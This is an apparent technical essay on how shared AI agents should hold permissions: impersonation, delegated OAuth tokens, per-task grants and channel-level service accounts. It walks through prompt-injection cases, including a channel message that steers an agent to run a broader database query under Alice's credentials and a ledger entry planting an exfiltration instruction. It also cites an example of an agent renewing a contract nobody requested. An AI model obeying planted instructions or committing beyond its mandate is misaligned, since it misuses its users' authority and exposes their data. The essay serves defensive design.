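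Only Alice can approve the call. The server compares the account that clicked the button with the one that started the conversation and rejects the approval if they differ, even if an administrator clicked. If Alice never answers, the call doesn't run. Mattermost doesn't let other channel members approve because Bob could then cause a call to run with Alice's credentials, making the agent a confused deputy.

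After the tool returns, Alice separately decides who sees the result. If she chooses Share, the channel sees the tool's arguments and result, and the agent's reply can use them openly. She can't undo this. If she chooses Keep Private, other members see that the tool ran but not what it received or returned. Earlier versions showed the arguments to everyone before the initiator approved the call, but Mattermost now shows a placeholder instead.

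Administrators can relax these steps for each tool. With the `ask` setting, Alice must approve every call. With `auto_run_in_dm`, the tool runs without approval in a private conversation with the agent but needs approval in a channel. With `auto_run_everywhere`, it also runs without approval in channels, and its results go to the channel before Alice can choose to keep them private.

The two Mattermost documents differ on what happens to a private result. Under the rules, the result remains available to the agent for its next reply, which must not reveal it. Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling for Secure Operations* describes leaving the result out of anything the agent uses to write a reply for the channel. The second approach is much safer because the model can't reveal a result it hasn't received.

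If a bot triggers the agent, there is no person to approve anything. By default, the agent ignores the bot's message. If the bot has a setting that turns the agent on, the agent gets only the tools marked `auto_run_everywhere`. The article on secure operations describes a stricter version that also removes Mattermost's built-in tools. In neither version does the agent trace a chain of automated messages back to a human whose authority it could use.

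The rules have an exception for MCP servers that use one shared key. A call to such a server still runs only if Alice approves it, but the key determines what the call can reach. Mattermost calls this "a different trust model". If the revenue database were behind such a server, Bob could get the total by asking for it and approving his own request.

### What an agent can do with all of Alice's authority

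Impersonation protects Alice's data from Bob's requests, but Alice's own agent can still misuse her access. If she can delete customer records, an agent that acts as her to write a weekly summary can delete them too. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) objects that an attacker who takes over such an agent can do everything the user's token allows. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, published three months after the account of Skipper, argues that an agent should have only enough authority for its task.

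The problem is worse on a personal computer. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that people do all their work under one account, with no good way to give an agent access to everything except, say, their password manager and bank account. Alpert expects companies to give agents their own credentials, which needn't include all of the user's permissions.

Defenders can reply that an agent may act as Alice without receiving all her permissions. Databricks' *Deploy an agent using on-behalf-of-user authorization* describes tokens that carry the user's identity but work only for the interfaces the agent has declared. GitLab's scopes and the newer Kubernetes limits are similar. This is a good answer, but it gives up part of the original view by moving toward delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and receives limited permissions. Such limits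 also do little to restrict a shell running under Alice's operating-system account, which can open every file she can.

Broad authority is more dangerous in a shared channel because other people can influence the agent. Suppose Bob writes, "When you next report revenue, include the ten largest contracts." Alice later asks for the quarterly total, and the model reads Bob's message as part of the conversation. It runs the larger query as Alice, and the database allows it. CloudZone's *AI Agent Authorization* notes that a valid token proves who the user is but not that the user wants the agent's next action. The confused deputy problem therefore remains, except that the agent now misuses Alice's authority instead of its own.

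CloudZone suggests attaching a declared intent to each tool call, so that a policy can compare it with the user's request. But if the model writes the declaration, Bob's message may have influenced the declaration as well as the call. Mattermost's approval step is better because it shows Alice the actual arguments before the query runs, though it depends on her reading them and doesn't apply to tools that run automatically. Mattermost seems to have expected onlookers to offer guidance. In its example, a section chief watching the channel asks for a wider date range, and the analyst has to call the agent again to run the new search. This is a sensible way to let Bob contribute without letting him control how Alice's credentials are used.

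### Whose name is in the log, and who is absent

If the agent deletes a file as Alice, a log may record only that Alice deleted it. She may not have known the agent would do this, and an investigator can't tell her mistake from the model's. Anthropic also argues against having a shared agent act as its users, and gives the agent its own account instead.

Logging both the user who made the request and the agent that carried it out answers this objection where the service supports it. Nasi and Leone describe such logs, and Kubernetes records the original caller beside the impersonated user. An older database that receives only Alice's login can't add the agent's name, so the harness has to keep its own record and somebody has to match it to the database's log.

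Scheduled work raises a different problem. Alice's weekly report might run at three in the morning, when she can't log in or approve anything. Storing her password or a long-lived token would solve that, but would also leave a powerful credential for other processes to find. Keycard's *Act on Behalf of Absent Users* describes an alternative from a company that sells identity software for agents:

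1. Alice logs in once and approves access to a particular service.
2. An administrator writes a policy that lets the agent impersonate users for that service. The default policies normally don't allow this.
3. When the job runs, the agent proves its own identity to Keycard and names Alice.
4. Keycard checks the policy and Alice's earlier approval, then issues a short-lived token for her.
5. The agent uses the token for one request and discards it. Keycard's log records both the agent and Alice.

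Nobody has to store Alice's token between jobs, but in Keycard's main example, anyone who holds the agent's own credential can get a token for any user who has approved the service. An administrator can limit the policy to one user, and the agent can prove its identity through the cloud platform it runs on instead of with a stored secret. For a shared agent, the operator should also keep token requests out of the shell. Otherwise, a command run for Bob could request a token in Alice's name.

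When no user is present, some products avoid choosing one for the agent to act as. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes running automatically triggered agents in a system session with restricted roles. This lets the job run without a user, but its permissions come from the system's configuration rather than from a particular person.

AuthZed, which sells authorization software, objects that an agent running as a user may stop working when that user changes jobs or loses access. This is the right behavior for security, and it happens because the agent loses whatever access the user loses, which is what makes impersonation attractive. If Alice leaves the company and it still wants her report, someone else who is allowed to read the revenue data has to take it over.

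### Bob asks, then Alice asks

Suppose the company adopts this view fully. The harness has its own account, each person's commands run in a fresh process under that person's account, and the shell can't reach anyone else's tokens. Bob asks for last quarter's revenue.

The ticket system refuses him, as it did before. The model then tries `psql`, but the password for Alice's weekly report is in her home directory, where `bob` can't read it. If Bob has his own database login, the database checks it and refuses the query. The saved report, `/work/revenue_q3.csv`, now belongs to `alice`, and the kernel won't let `bob` open it unless its permissions allow others to read it. The operating system can now distinguish Bob from Alice, which it couldn't do under the shared `agent` account.

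Having the agent act as Bob is too strict if the company is willing to let him know the quarterly total. The database administrator can then give him access to a table of totals without the individual contracts. If everyone shares one database login, acting as Bob doesn't change what the agent can do there.

Now Alice asks the same question in the team channel. The harness runs the query as Alice, the database correctly returns the total, and the agent posts it where Bob can read it. Every access check worked, but they covered only Alice's permissions, not those of the people reading the answer. Mattermost's Keep Private option would let her prevent this if she remembers that Bob is in the channel. Cloudflare checks each viewer's permissions when they open a saved query, but that check doesn't cover a number already posted in a chat message.

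The total also stays in the conversation that the harness sends to the model. If Bob then asks for the monthly average, the model can divide the total by three and answer. It doesn't need to make a request as Bob, so no service gets the chance to refuse one.

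## The view that the agent should receive only part of the user's authority

The main alternative to impersonation is delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and receives only part of the user's authority. An agent writing Alice's weekly report could read the revenue figures but not delete customer records, and a service that supports delegation would receive both Alice's name and the agent's.

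### The permissions that three sets share

A permission is an operation on a resource, such as reading the sales table. The fullest version of delegation combines three sets of permissions:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, which keeps only what all the sets have in common. $P_{\text{user}}$ is everything the requester may do. $P_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's ceiling, the most the operator will let it do for anyone. $P_{\text{task}}$ is the set of permissions granted for the current task.

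Suppose Alice may read the sales table, delete customer records and change code. The agent's ceiling lets it read the sales table and code, and the grant for her report covers only reading the sales table. The agent can then read that table and do nothing else. If a document it reads contains a planted instruction to delete customers, the deletion fails because neither the ceiling nor the grant includes it. If Bob asks for revenue, the request fails because his own permissions don't include the sales table, whatever the ceiling and grant allow.

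An intersection can only remove permissions, so the agent can never do more for Bob than Bob could do himself. This prevents the simplest form of the confused deputy problem, but it also stops the agent from doing useful things that the user lacks permission to do. For example, a strict intersection would have stopped Tymshare's compiler from recording its usage statistics. If the company wants Bob to learn the quarterly total from the agent, it has to either give Bob permission to read the total or let the agent use some authority of its own.

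### Exchanging one token for a narrower one

The standard way to obtain a delegated token is to exchange other tokens for it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the procedure, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020 as RFC 8693. Suppose the harness wants to look up a ticket for Alice. It sends an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, a request with these main fields:

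- **`subject_token`** identifies the person the request is for. Here it is a token from Alice's login. This field is required.
- **`actor_token`** identifies whoever will do the work, here the agent. It is optional.
- **`audience`** names the service that should accept the new token, here the ticket system. In OAuth, the audience is a service, not the people who will read the agent's answer.
- **`scope`** lists the permissions the harness wants, such as `tickets:read`.

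The authorization server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and either refuses or issues a new token. The new token is often a JSON Web Token, a signed set of named values called claims. Alice's might contain:

```json
{
  "aud": "ticket-system",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "exp": 1796428800,
  "act": { "sub": "team-agent" }
}
```

The `sub` (subject) claim identifies Alice, and the `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent working for her. The `aud` (audience) claim restricts the token to the ticket system, and the `exp` (expiration) claim sets when the token expires.

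If the harness leaves out the actor token, the server has no actor to put in the `act` claim, so the result can only be impersonation. Impersonation and delegation differ in whether the token identifies the agent to the service, but not necessarily in how much the agent may do. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can have a narrow scope or work only once. A token that names both Alice and the agent can still carry far too much authority if nobody narrows its scope.

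Alice's original token can also contain a `may_act` claim, which names a party that may act for her. The authorization server can check this claim before it issues a new token. It should also authenticate the program making the request, since otherwise anyone who steals Alice's token can exchange it for others.

An exchange creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens. If the company revokes Alice's login token, the delegated token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on the revocation. In the standard's examples, one new token lasts a minute and others last an hour.

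### Red Hat's Bob and the swapped names

Red Hat built a demonstration of the first two sets, the user's permissions and the agent's, and describes both as lists of departments. Its user, a different Bob from the one in the team channel, has access to finance and administration. He uses an agent called `summarizer-tech`, whose permissions are limited to finance and engineering. Finance is the only department on both lists.

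| Document | Bob directly | Bob through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering roadmap | No | No |
| Fourth-quarter financial report | Yes | Yes |
| Administration policies | Yes | No |
| Human resources guidelines | No | No |
| Summary of a company meeting (public) | Yes | Yes |

Bob can now read two documents instead of three. Another agent, `reviewer-general`, has access to every department but still can't show him the human resources guidelines. The agents carry no tokens, and a separate policy engine checks permissions and rejects any agent request not made on behalf of a user. However, the demonstration doesn't limit permissions by task, so an agent that needs one finance document can read all of them.

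Red Hat describes its tokens as following RFC 8693, but the user and the agent are in the opposite fields. In its token for Alice, `sub` contains the agent and `act` contains Alice. Under the standard, this would mean that Alice is acting for the agent.

The error becomes serious when one agent calls another. If `summarizer-tech` calls `reviewer-ops`, Red Hat's token has `reviewer-ops` in `sub`, `summarizer-tech` in `act`, and Alice in a second `act` claim nested inside the first. In the standard by Jones and colleagues, nested `act` claims record earlier actors. They are "informational only", and services must not use them in access decisions. A service that followed the standard would therefore check the two agents but ignore Alice, the only person involved.

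Red Hat's own policy engine avoids this problem because it intersects the permissions of everyone in the chain. That rule also departs from the standard, and the two can give different answers even when the names are in the right places. Suppose Alice, who can access engineering and finance, calls an agent limited to human resources, and that agent calls `reviewer-general`. Under Red Hat's rule, the request fails because the three have no department in common. Under the standard's rule, a service considers only Alice and the current agent, `reviewer-general`, who share engineering and finance. The human resources agent could then reach finance documents through `reviewer-general`, although its own permissions exclude them.

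Red Hat's rule is safer. A system that follows the standard can get the same result if the authorization server narrows the scope at every exchange, because services must consider the scope. But the standard doesn't require the server to narrow it. Red Hat's tokens work in its own demonstration, but it would be unwise to send them to a service that someone else wrote from the RFC.

### Vault and AgentCore

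HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and other secrets and releases them to authorized programs. The company's tutorial *Secure agent permissions with Vault* implements all three sets for an agent that reviews code for a developer named Danielle. She can read and change secrets for code repositories and production systems, but the agent only needs to read one GitHub token.

HashiCorp follows the RFC's order, with Danielle in `sub` and the agent in `act`. At each request, Vault looks up Danielle's policies. It then finds the agent in a registry and applies the ceiling recorded there, which allows the agent to read repository secrets but not to change them. Finally, it compares the request with a list in the token of what this session may access. The tutorial tries four requests:

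| Request | Danielle's policies | Agent's ceiling | Session grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the GitHub token | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allowed |
| Change the GitHub token | Allow | Deny | Not needed | Denied |
| Read the production database password | Allow | Deny | Not needed | Denied |
| Read the GitHub token with a grant for another secret | Allow | Allow | Deny | Denied |

Vault's log records what an investigator would want: the agent's name, the policies that allowed the request and the session's grant. If the token has no session list, Vault applies only the first two sets, and it applies the agent's ceiling only if the token has an `act` claim. Auth0, the tutorial's login service, adds that claim only if an operator configures an extra exchange. The features also require a beta version of Vault's paid edition.

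A larger gap is that Vault controls whether the agent may read the GitHub token, but GitHub alone determines what the token can do. The token may permit more than the review needs, and it doesn't expire when the agent's access to Vault does. The Railway token in the PocketOS case had the same fault. An operator therefore has to limit the secret's permissions and lifetime as well as access to it.

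Amazon takes a different approach in AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends that every agent have its own identity, separate from any person's. When an agent works for a user, it sends the user's login token to AgentCore, which verifies it and returns a token that belongs to the agent and carries the user's details as claims. AgentCore can also store the tokens that users have approved for outside services, separately for each agent and each user, so an agent working for Bob can't retrieve a token that it obtained for Alice. This is useful for a shared agent, but the harness still has to present Bob's login when the agent works for Bob.

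A token that names both the user and the agent doesn't by itself limit the agent to the permissions they share. With AgentCore, the services that receive the user's details have to apply that user's permissions. AgentCore's gateway, which passes on tool calls, runs under a single role. If a service behind it authenticates only the gateway and ignores the user's name, every user gets the same access.

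AWS also describes a do-it-yourself version based on Cognito, its login product. It uses yet another arrangement of names:

| System | Claim with the user's name | Claim with the agent's name |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | `sub` | `act` |
| HashiCorp | `sub` | `act` |
| Red Hat | `act` | `sub` |
| AWS, with Cognito | `onBehalfOf` | `sub` |

A service that expects one arrangement and receives another could mistake the agent for the user.

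### Cloudflare's ceiling, which can only shrink

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model of August 2026 focuses on the third set, the grant for the task. A task is a single run of an agent, so each run of a scheduled job is a separate task.

Someone first writes a template of permissions for each kind of task, such as reading three tables and posting to one channel. When a task starts, the system limits the agent to permissions that are in the template and are held by both the person behind the task and the agent's service. It then applies any rules set by the data's owners. Nobody can raise the resulting limit while the task runs. If the agent needs more authority, someone has to authorize a new task.

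The agent's token works only with a cryptographic key that the harness holds and the model never receives, so someone who copies just the token can't use it. Cloudflare suggests an OAuth extension called DPoP, in which the harness uses the key to sign a proof for each request. The proof covers the web address and the type of request, but not the request's contents, so it wouldn't reveal a change to the arguments. Cloudflare therefore has the harness finalize the request, check it and send exactly what it checked.

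The most original part is the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions during a task. Cloudflare's example is a nightly finance job with a ten-minute limit. The job is allowed to download a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with a vendor and post a summary to the finance channel.

1. The agent requests the processor's report. A policy marks the report as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model.
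2. The system removes the agent's access to the processor and to vendor support. The harness and the network controls each confirm the change.
3. The harness releases the report, and the agent goes on to read the ledgers.
4. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.
5. The agent tries to open the case. The harness refuses, although the original ceiling allowed it, and the network blocks a direct connection as well.
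6. The agent can still post its summary, which has a fixed format with no free text.

A plain intersection would not have stopped this attack, because the agent had good reason to read the ledgers and, on some nights, to contact support. The danger came from doing both in that order. But a ratchet with crude rules will also block harmless work. If there were a real problem to report, this agent couldn't open a support case after reading the protected report, and someone would have to start a new task to open one.

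Cloudflare presents the model as an architecture and reports no tests of it. It also limits the model to tasks that run under one authority and doesn't claim to solve the case where Alice and Bob share an agent.

Dantuluri and Sundi ran a small test of the general idea of narrowing. They wrote a program of about 160 lines that issues a more limited token each time one agent hands work to another. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised agent at the end of the chain could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents passed along one broad token. The difference is large mainly because the test gave each agent a tiny task that required few permissions, so the result is weak evidence of how small the grants could be in a real company.

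### Scopes that don't match, and services without them

Intersecting the user's permissions with the agent's requires describing both in the same terms. Red Hat's demonstration does this by using the same list of departments for users and agents. In a real company, each service describes permissions in its own way, and Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of each scope to the service. An authorization server therefore cannot determine from the standard whether `reports:view` in one system covers more or less than permission to query a table in another.

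A single token request for several services can also include more authority than the agent needs. If the request names two services and two scopes, it covers both scopes at both services. For example, a harness that needs to read from the code repository and write to the ticket system might request `read` and `write` for the two together. That request also includes permission to write to the repository. The harness can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each service.

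Many services have no scope that is narrow enough. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, give the example of an agent that needs to add one event to a calendar but receives access to the entire calendar. They built a layer that intercepts the agent's calls and applies finer permissions than the service offers. For each application, someone supplies four things:

- a tree of resources, such as years that contain months and months that contain days
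- a list of actions, such as reading, writing and creating
- a function that works out which permissions a call needs from its name and arguments
- a function that subtracts the permissions the agent has from the ones it needs.

The layer subtracts what the agent has permission to access from what a call requests, and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose a call would read events from January 1 to February 15, but the agent has permission to read only January. The first half of February remains, so the layer blocks the call. For agents that use a web browser, the layer covers the forbidden parts of a page with dark boxes before the agent sees it.

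Sharma and Grossman tried this with Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June 2026 could see that month but not July, and it couldn't add an event on June 29. It could book a flight only after the user had approved that flight, and it needed a further permission to read the user's credit card. The same permissions worked whether the agent called an interface or used a browser. In these demonstrations, the researchers deliberately triggered the requests that should fail. They give no figures for how many attacks the layer stops or how much ordinary work it disrupts.

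How well the layer works depends on the functions people write for it, and Sharma and Grossman call writing and maintaining them their most significant practical limitation. Mistakes are easy to make. The calendar function in their own paper infers the action from words in the operation's name. A name containing "create" or "add" counts as creating, one containing "update" or "edit" counts as writing, and everything else counts as reading, so an operation named `delete_event` would apparently count as reading.

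The layer restricts an agent regardless of who is using it, so the harness would have to keep separate permissions for Alice and Bob. The layer also checks only the calls that pass through it, so a shell that holds the calendar's real credential could bypass it by contacting the calendar directly.

### Who decides what a task needs

All of these systems enforce a task's grant, but writing the grant is harder. Sharma and Grossman leave open what good permissions for a task would be. Cloudflare's templates suit a job that runs every night, since someone can study the job once and refine its template later. Cloudflare proposes using logs to refine it. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system suggests removing it, and if work keeps failing because a permission is missing, the system suggests adding it. A person has to approve each change, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden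 request until it looks normal, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency.

Bob's question in the team channel has no template. The operator could write a grant broad enough to cover any question people are likely to ask, but then the third set restricts little. The agent could ask the user for each permission when it needs it, but this is slow and soon teaches people to click "approve" without reading. Or a model could infer the grant from the request. AC4A can either ask the user to confirm the model's suggestion or, in a mode called "YOLO", add the permission automatically and have the agent try again. Sharma and Grossman say YOLO isn't secure.

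A model that infers the task's grant may have read the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker may be able to widen the grant. The user's permissions and the agent's ceiling would still limit the agent's access as long as the model can't change them, which is a good reason to set a strict ceiling even when the task's grant is supposed to be narrow.

MCP lets permissions grow as the work proceeds. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that receives a token with too little scope should reply with the scopes the operation needs. The client should then request a new token that covers both those scopes and the ones it requested before. The user does not have to approve everything in advance, but a long session accumulates permissions. Cloudflare's tasks lose permissions instead, and Cloudflare would permit a request for more only within the task's original ceiling.

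Some limits are hard to express as permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract. The payment service might receive the same kind of call for the renewal as for an approved invoice, so a rule about operations and resources wouldn't separate the two. OpenAI recommends a separate approval for new commitments.

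A grant also has to end with the task. AC4A's permissions last until someone removes them, so if Alice lets the agent change one event on Friday, it could later delete a different event on the same date.

### A narrow token in a shared shell

In the last step of HashiCorp's tutorial, a script obtains a token for the one secret the session needs, stores it in the environment variable `VAULT_TOKEN` and starts the coding agent. Every command the agent runs inherits the variable. For Danielle working alone, this is much better than a permanent key in a file.

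In the team's long-lived shell, Bob's commands would inherit Alice's token too. Suppose the token can read only the sales table and lasts only ten minutes. If Bob asks for the figure in the fifth minute, the database receives a valid request from the agent on Alice's behalf, and he gets the figure. The narrow scope would stop him from deleting customers or reading the payroll, but it would still let him read the sales data, which he isn't allowed to see.

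The tutorial's script also takes a shortcut by signing tokens with a private key kept on the same machine, and under the same account, as the agent. This shortcut should not be copied into a shared system. If the agent can read the key, it can make itself a new token for a different secret. With several users, it could also put any of their names in the token.

Requiring a key to use the token gives only limited protection. Dantuluri and Sundi tied each token to the identity of the program that was supposed to use it, and their system resisted all 11 attacks they tried on its design. In a separate test, a stolen token worked for an attacker who could present the victim's program identity. Such a check protects against someone who copies the token to another machine, but it can't separate Alice's commands from Bob's in one shell, because both come from the same program under the same account.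 Cloudflare's design is better in this respect because it keeps the key in the harness and out of the shell, but the harness must then track whose task each command belongs to.

### Where the standards stand

A company can already use RFC 8693, a published standard, to name both Alice and the agent in a token. Standards for the rest of the arrangement are less settled.

MCP's authorization rules, in the revision of July 28, 2026, are optional and cover only servers that clients reach over the web. They forbid a common shortcut, in which a server that needs to call another service passes on the token it received from the client. The server must instead use a separate token for that service, which it could obtain through a token exchange. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the revision but no fundamentally new concepts. Most help a client establish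 which authorization server to trust, and the others concern long-running work. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that MCP still has no way to narrow authority each time one agent calls another, or to record that chain of calls. They compared nine standards and techniques against eight requirements for governing agents and found that none met all eight.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. OpenAI's guide cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and a summary by CAISI, NIST's AI center, of public responses about agent security. Neither is a finished standard for agent identity.

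Several proposals are in progress at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and drafts expire after six months unless updated. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has the most support, and its authors work for companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. It applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. An IETF working group on the identity of running software has adopted the draft, which means the group has agreed to work on the text, though it can still change. A version under the group's name replaced the original draft in September 2026.

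In *AAuth Protocol*, Hardt (2026) proposes a new protocol rather than an extension of OAuth. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity that any service could verify, even if the agent had never registered there. The protocol also includes "missions", which require approval and are logged, but Hardt doesn't intend them as a policy language, so an operator would still need another way to specify the exact permissions for a task. Unlike RFC 8693, the protocol has no claim for the chain of delegation. The eleventh revision appeared on September 25, 2026, and remains an individual proposal that no working group has adopted.

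Two other drafts try to fix the part of RFC 8693 that Red Hat got backwards. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors, and proposes six ways to do it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a single structure for the `act` claim across several kinds of token. Services from different companies could then tell the user's name from the agent's in the same way. Each company would still have to decide which agents may act for which people.

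## The view that a shared agent should have its own account

Impersonation and delegation both start from one person's permissions. A company can instead give the agent its own accounts and decide what those accounts can access, regardless of who is asking. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Tag, an agent for the team chat service Slack. It released Claude Tag in June 2026 and still labels it a public beta. Anyone in a channel can give the agent a task by mentioning @Claude.

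### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues that having an agent act as the user "breaks down" when several people steer it. Its example is a channel where three engineers and a product manager are debugging together. They have different permissions, and no one person's permissions would always be the right ones for the agent to use.

A walkthrough in the product's documentation illustrates the difficulty. Jordan asks Claude for the open items before a launch. Four minutes later, Sam replies in the same thread asking for some vendor quotes to be included, and Claude adds them to the work in progress. The resulting answer responds to both Jordan's request and Sam's. Anthropic intends this, and says that an active session belongs to everyone in the thread.

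The other argument for a separate account is that the agent keeps working after the requester has left. Claude can schedule its own tasks and respond to events when everyone has logged off. Anthropic says the length of tasks that agents can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, so it expects agents to do more of their work unattended.

Neither point rules out using a person's permissions. Mattermost uses those of the person who triggered the agent, and Keycard can issue tokens for someone who is absent. But under Mattermost's rule, Sam cannot redirect Jordan's task without starting a new one, and a nightly task that runs as Alice fails when she changes jobs. If the team owns the work, it is reasonable for the team's agent to have its own account.

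### How an administrator sets it up

Claude has a separate account in each system it uses. Its Slack messages come from the Claude app and its pull requests from a separate GitHub app. For a data warehouse, it uses a service account, which belongs to a program. An administrator creates these accounts and groups the access into bundles, which can hold credentials, code repositories, allowed web domains and standing instructions.

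An administrator can attach a bundle to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel, and a channel gets everything attached at any of those levels. If two bundles contain credentials for the same service, Claude uses the credential from the bundle attached at the narrowest level. According to Anthropic, Claude doesn't try the other credential if the service rejects the first. An administrator can therefore replace a powerful workspace credential with a read-only one in a particular channel. Repositories can't be restricted this way, because a channel keeps all the workspace's repositories even if its own bundle has fewer.

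Each private channel has its own identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one. In the legal team's channel, for example, Claude can't reach code unless someone has granted access to it there. Anthropic says that what Claude learns in a private channel never appears in the wider workspace. In one-to-one direct messages, Claude instead uses the person's own account and connectors (the tools that person has linked to it), so its access depends on that person's permissions.

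This arrangement suits a shell, which can't distinguish Bob's commands from Alice's, because everyone in the channel has the same access. The software has to enforce the boundary between channels rather than between users. Each thread runs in its own sandbox, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the channel's credentials, so Bob's thread shouldn't contain a password or report left over from Alice's. But if Bob replies in Alice's thread, he continues her session, including whatever the agent has already read there.

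### The repository that a member can't open

Anthropic says the main consequence is that a member who has no access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel has access. The question changes from what the user can do to "what can this agent do in this compartment?" Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary for autonomous agents that serve several people.

This is a confused deputy by the four conditions given earlier. It differs from the Tymshare case, where nobody had decided that customers could overwrite the billing file, because here an administrator has decided that the channel may read the repository. Whether that decision covers a particular member depends on whether the administrator thought about everyone in the channel, including people who would join later.

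With its own account, the agent can also tell Bob the quarterly total even if he has no database login, provided the company gives the channel's service account access to a table of totals.

The same rule limits users who have more privileges than the agent. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) points out that nobody can give the channel's agent their own privileges. If Alice is allowed to delete customer records but the service account isn't, an instruction planted in the channel can't make Claude use her authority to delete them.

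Anthropic went further in June and argued that a shared channel could never be a "side door" to anyone's private documents, because the agent didn't use anyone's personal credentials there. That is true only if the accounts it uses belong to the agent. Tenable found that, for services such as Google Drive, a bundle reuses the login of whichever administrator connected it. An administrator who connected a personal account would give the whole channel access to that account's files. Anthropic warns against this in its setup guides and tells administrators to create a dedicated account.

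### Centaur and the difficulty of merging permissions

Paradigm, an investment firm, has released an open-source agent called Centaur that faces the same problem. Centaur's *Iron-Proxy*, a design sketch in a preview of its documentation, proposes a different rule. A grant connects a person or a channel to a stored secret, together with a list of permitted operations and conditions such as an expiry time. If $G(x,s)$ stands for the grants that $x$ has for service $s$, the agent's permissions are:

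$$P_{\text{effective}}(s)=\begin{cases}G(\text{channel},s) & \text{if the channel has grants for } s\\ G(\text{requester},s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the incident-response channel has a grant to read the production database. Everyone in the channel can then read the database through the agent, even if their own permissions don't allow it. In a direct message, or in a channel with no database grant, the agent uses the requester's grants.

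The channel's grants replace the requester's. If Alice may read the whole database but the channel may read only two parts, she gets only those two. Adding one grant to a channel can therefore widen Bob's access and narrow Alice's.

Centaur's developers chose channels because merging different people's permissions soon becomes complicated. They ask how one would combine permission to administer one GitHub organization with permission to read another's repositories. These two permissions do have an intersection, which is empty if the organizations share nothing, but in practice software has to translate every service's permissions into a common form before it can compare them.

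Channel grants don't remove all of that work. The developers still list translating each service's permissions among the hard parts of their design, because administrators need to compare and audit grants. But channel grants do avoid the need to calculate a new combination of permissions for every group of people.

The argument also assumes that people gathered in a channel for one purpose should see similar things, which the developers consider reasonable. This is often true of an incident team, but it isn't true of Alice and Bob, who share a channel and work together every day although only one of them may read the revenue database. The sketch is meant to stop people from using the agent to see what they shouldn't, and its channel rule does that only where the administrator's grants are appropriate for every member.

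Paradigm's *Centaur 2.0* reports that more than 80% of Centaur sessions take place in shared channels. This is good evidence that shared agents aren't rare, at least among Centaur's users, but it doesn't show that the people in those channels should have had the same access. The announcement also describes a stricter rule than the sketch's. A direct message can use a person's connected accounts, while a shared channel gets only what someone has granted to that team. The announcement mentions no fallback to the requester's grants.

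### Fixed or user credentials in LangSmith Fleet

LangChain leaves the decision to whoever builds the agent. In its product LangSmith Fleet, an agent is either an "Assistant", which uses the credentials of the person talking to it, or a "Claw", which uses the same credentials for everyone. The builder can't change this setting later.

*Two different types of agent authorization* (Chase, 2026) traces the idea of giving an agent its own account to OpenClaw. Before OpenClaw, most people assumed that an agent would act on behalf of its user. Then people built OpenClaw agents that used their owners' credentials, and let others talk to them. Such an agent might reveal its owner's private documents to anyone who asked, so some owners created dedicated accounts for their agents in document services such as Notion.

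However, fixed credentials may belong to a person rather than the agent. One of Chase's Claws answers product questions and has its own Notion account, the kind of separate account that Anthropic recommends. Another answers incoming email by checking Chase's own calendar, no matter who wrote in. This gives strangers limited use of Chase's access, so the agent needs approval before it sends anything.

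Teams can't always choose between fixed and per-user credentials. LangChain says that agents running in channels or on schedules need fixed credentials. In March, Chase described an Assistant that worked in Slack, but said that Assistants were available only in channels where Fleet could match a chat user to a Fleet account. The credential setting applies to the whole agent, so a team that wanted shared access to tickets and personal access to revenue data would probably need two agents.

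### A channel invitation as an access grant

The sharpest criticism of Claude Tag has come from companies that sell security products. In *Claude Tag*, written for the identity-security company Oasis, Dern (2026) describes a private channel for the launch of a billing feature. An administrator has connected the channel to the analytics warehouse and two code repositories. Someone adds a marketer who has never had access to any of these. She asks Claude how many enterprise accounts signed up last week, and it reads the number from the warehouse. She could also ask for the checkout service's source code, including any keys a developer had left in it.

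Nobody approved her access to the warehouse, and the team that normally reviews such requests never received one. "A Slack invite is now an access grant," Dern writes. After the launch, people stop posting in the channel, but the bundle and everyone's membership remain active.

Tenable, which sells security software and describes an ongoing partnership with Anthropic, says instead that channel invitations "do not confer new permissions". This is right in the narrow sense that the marketer still can't log in to the warehouse, but she can get its data. The disagreement is mostly about what to call a permission, since Tenable itself advises customers to manage channel membership as an access boundary.

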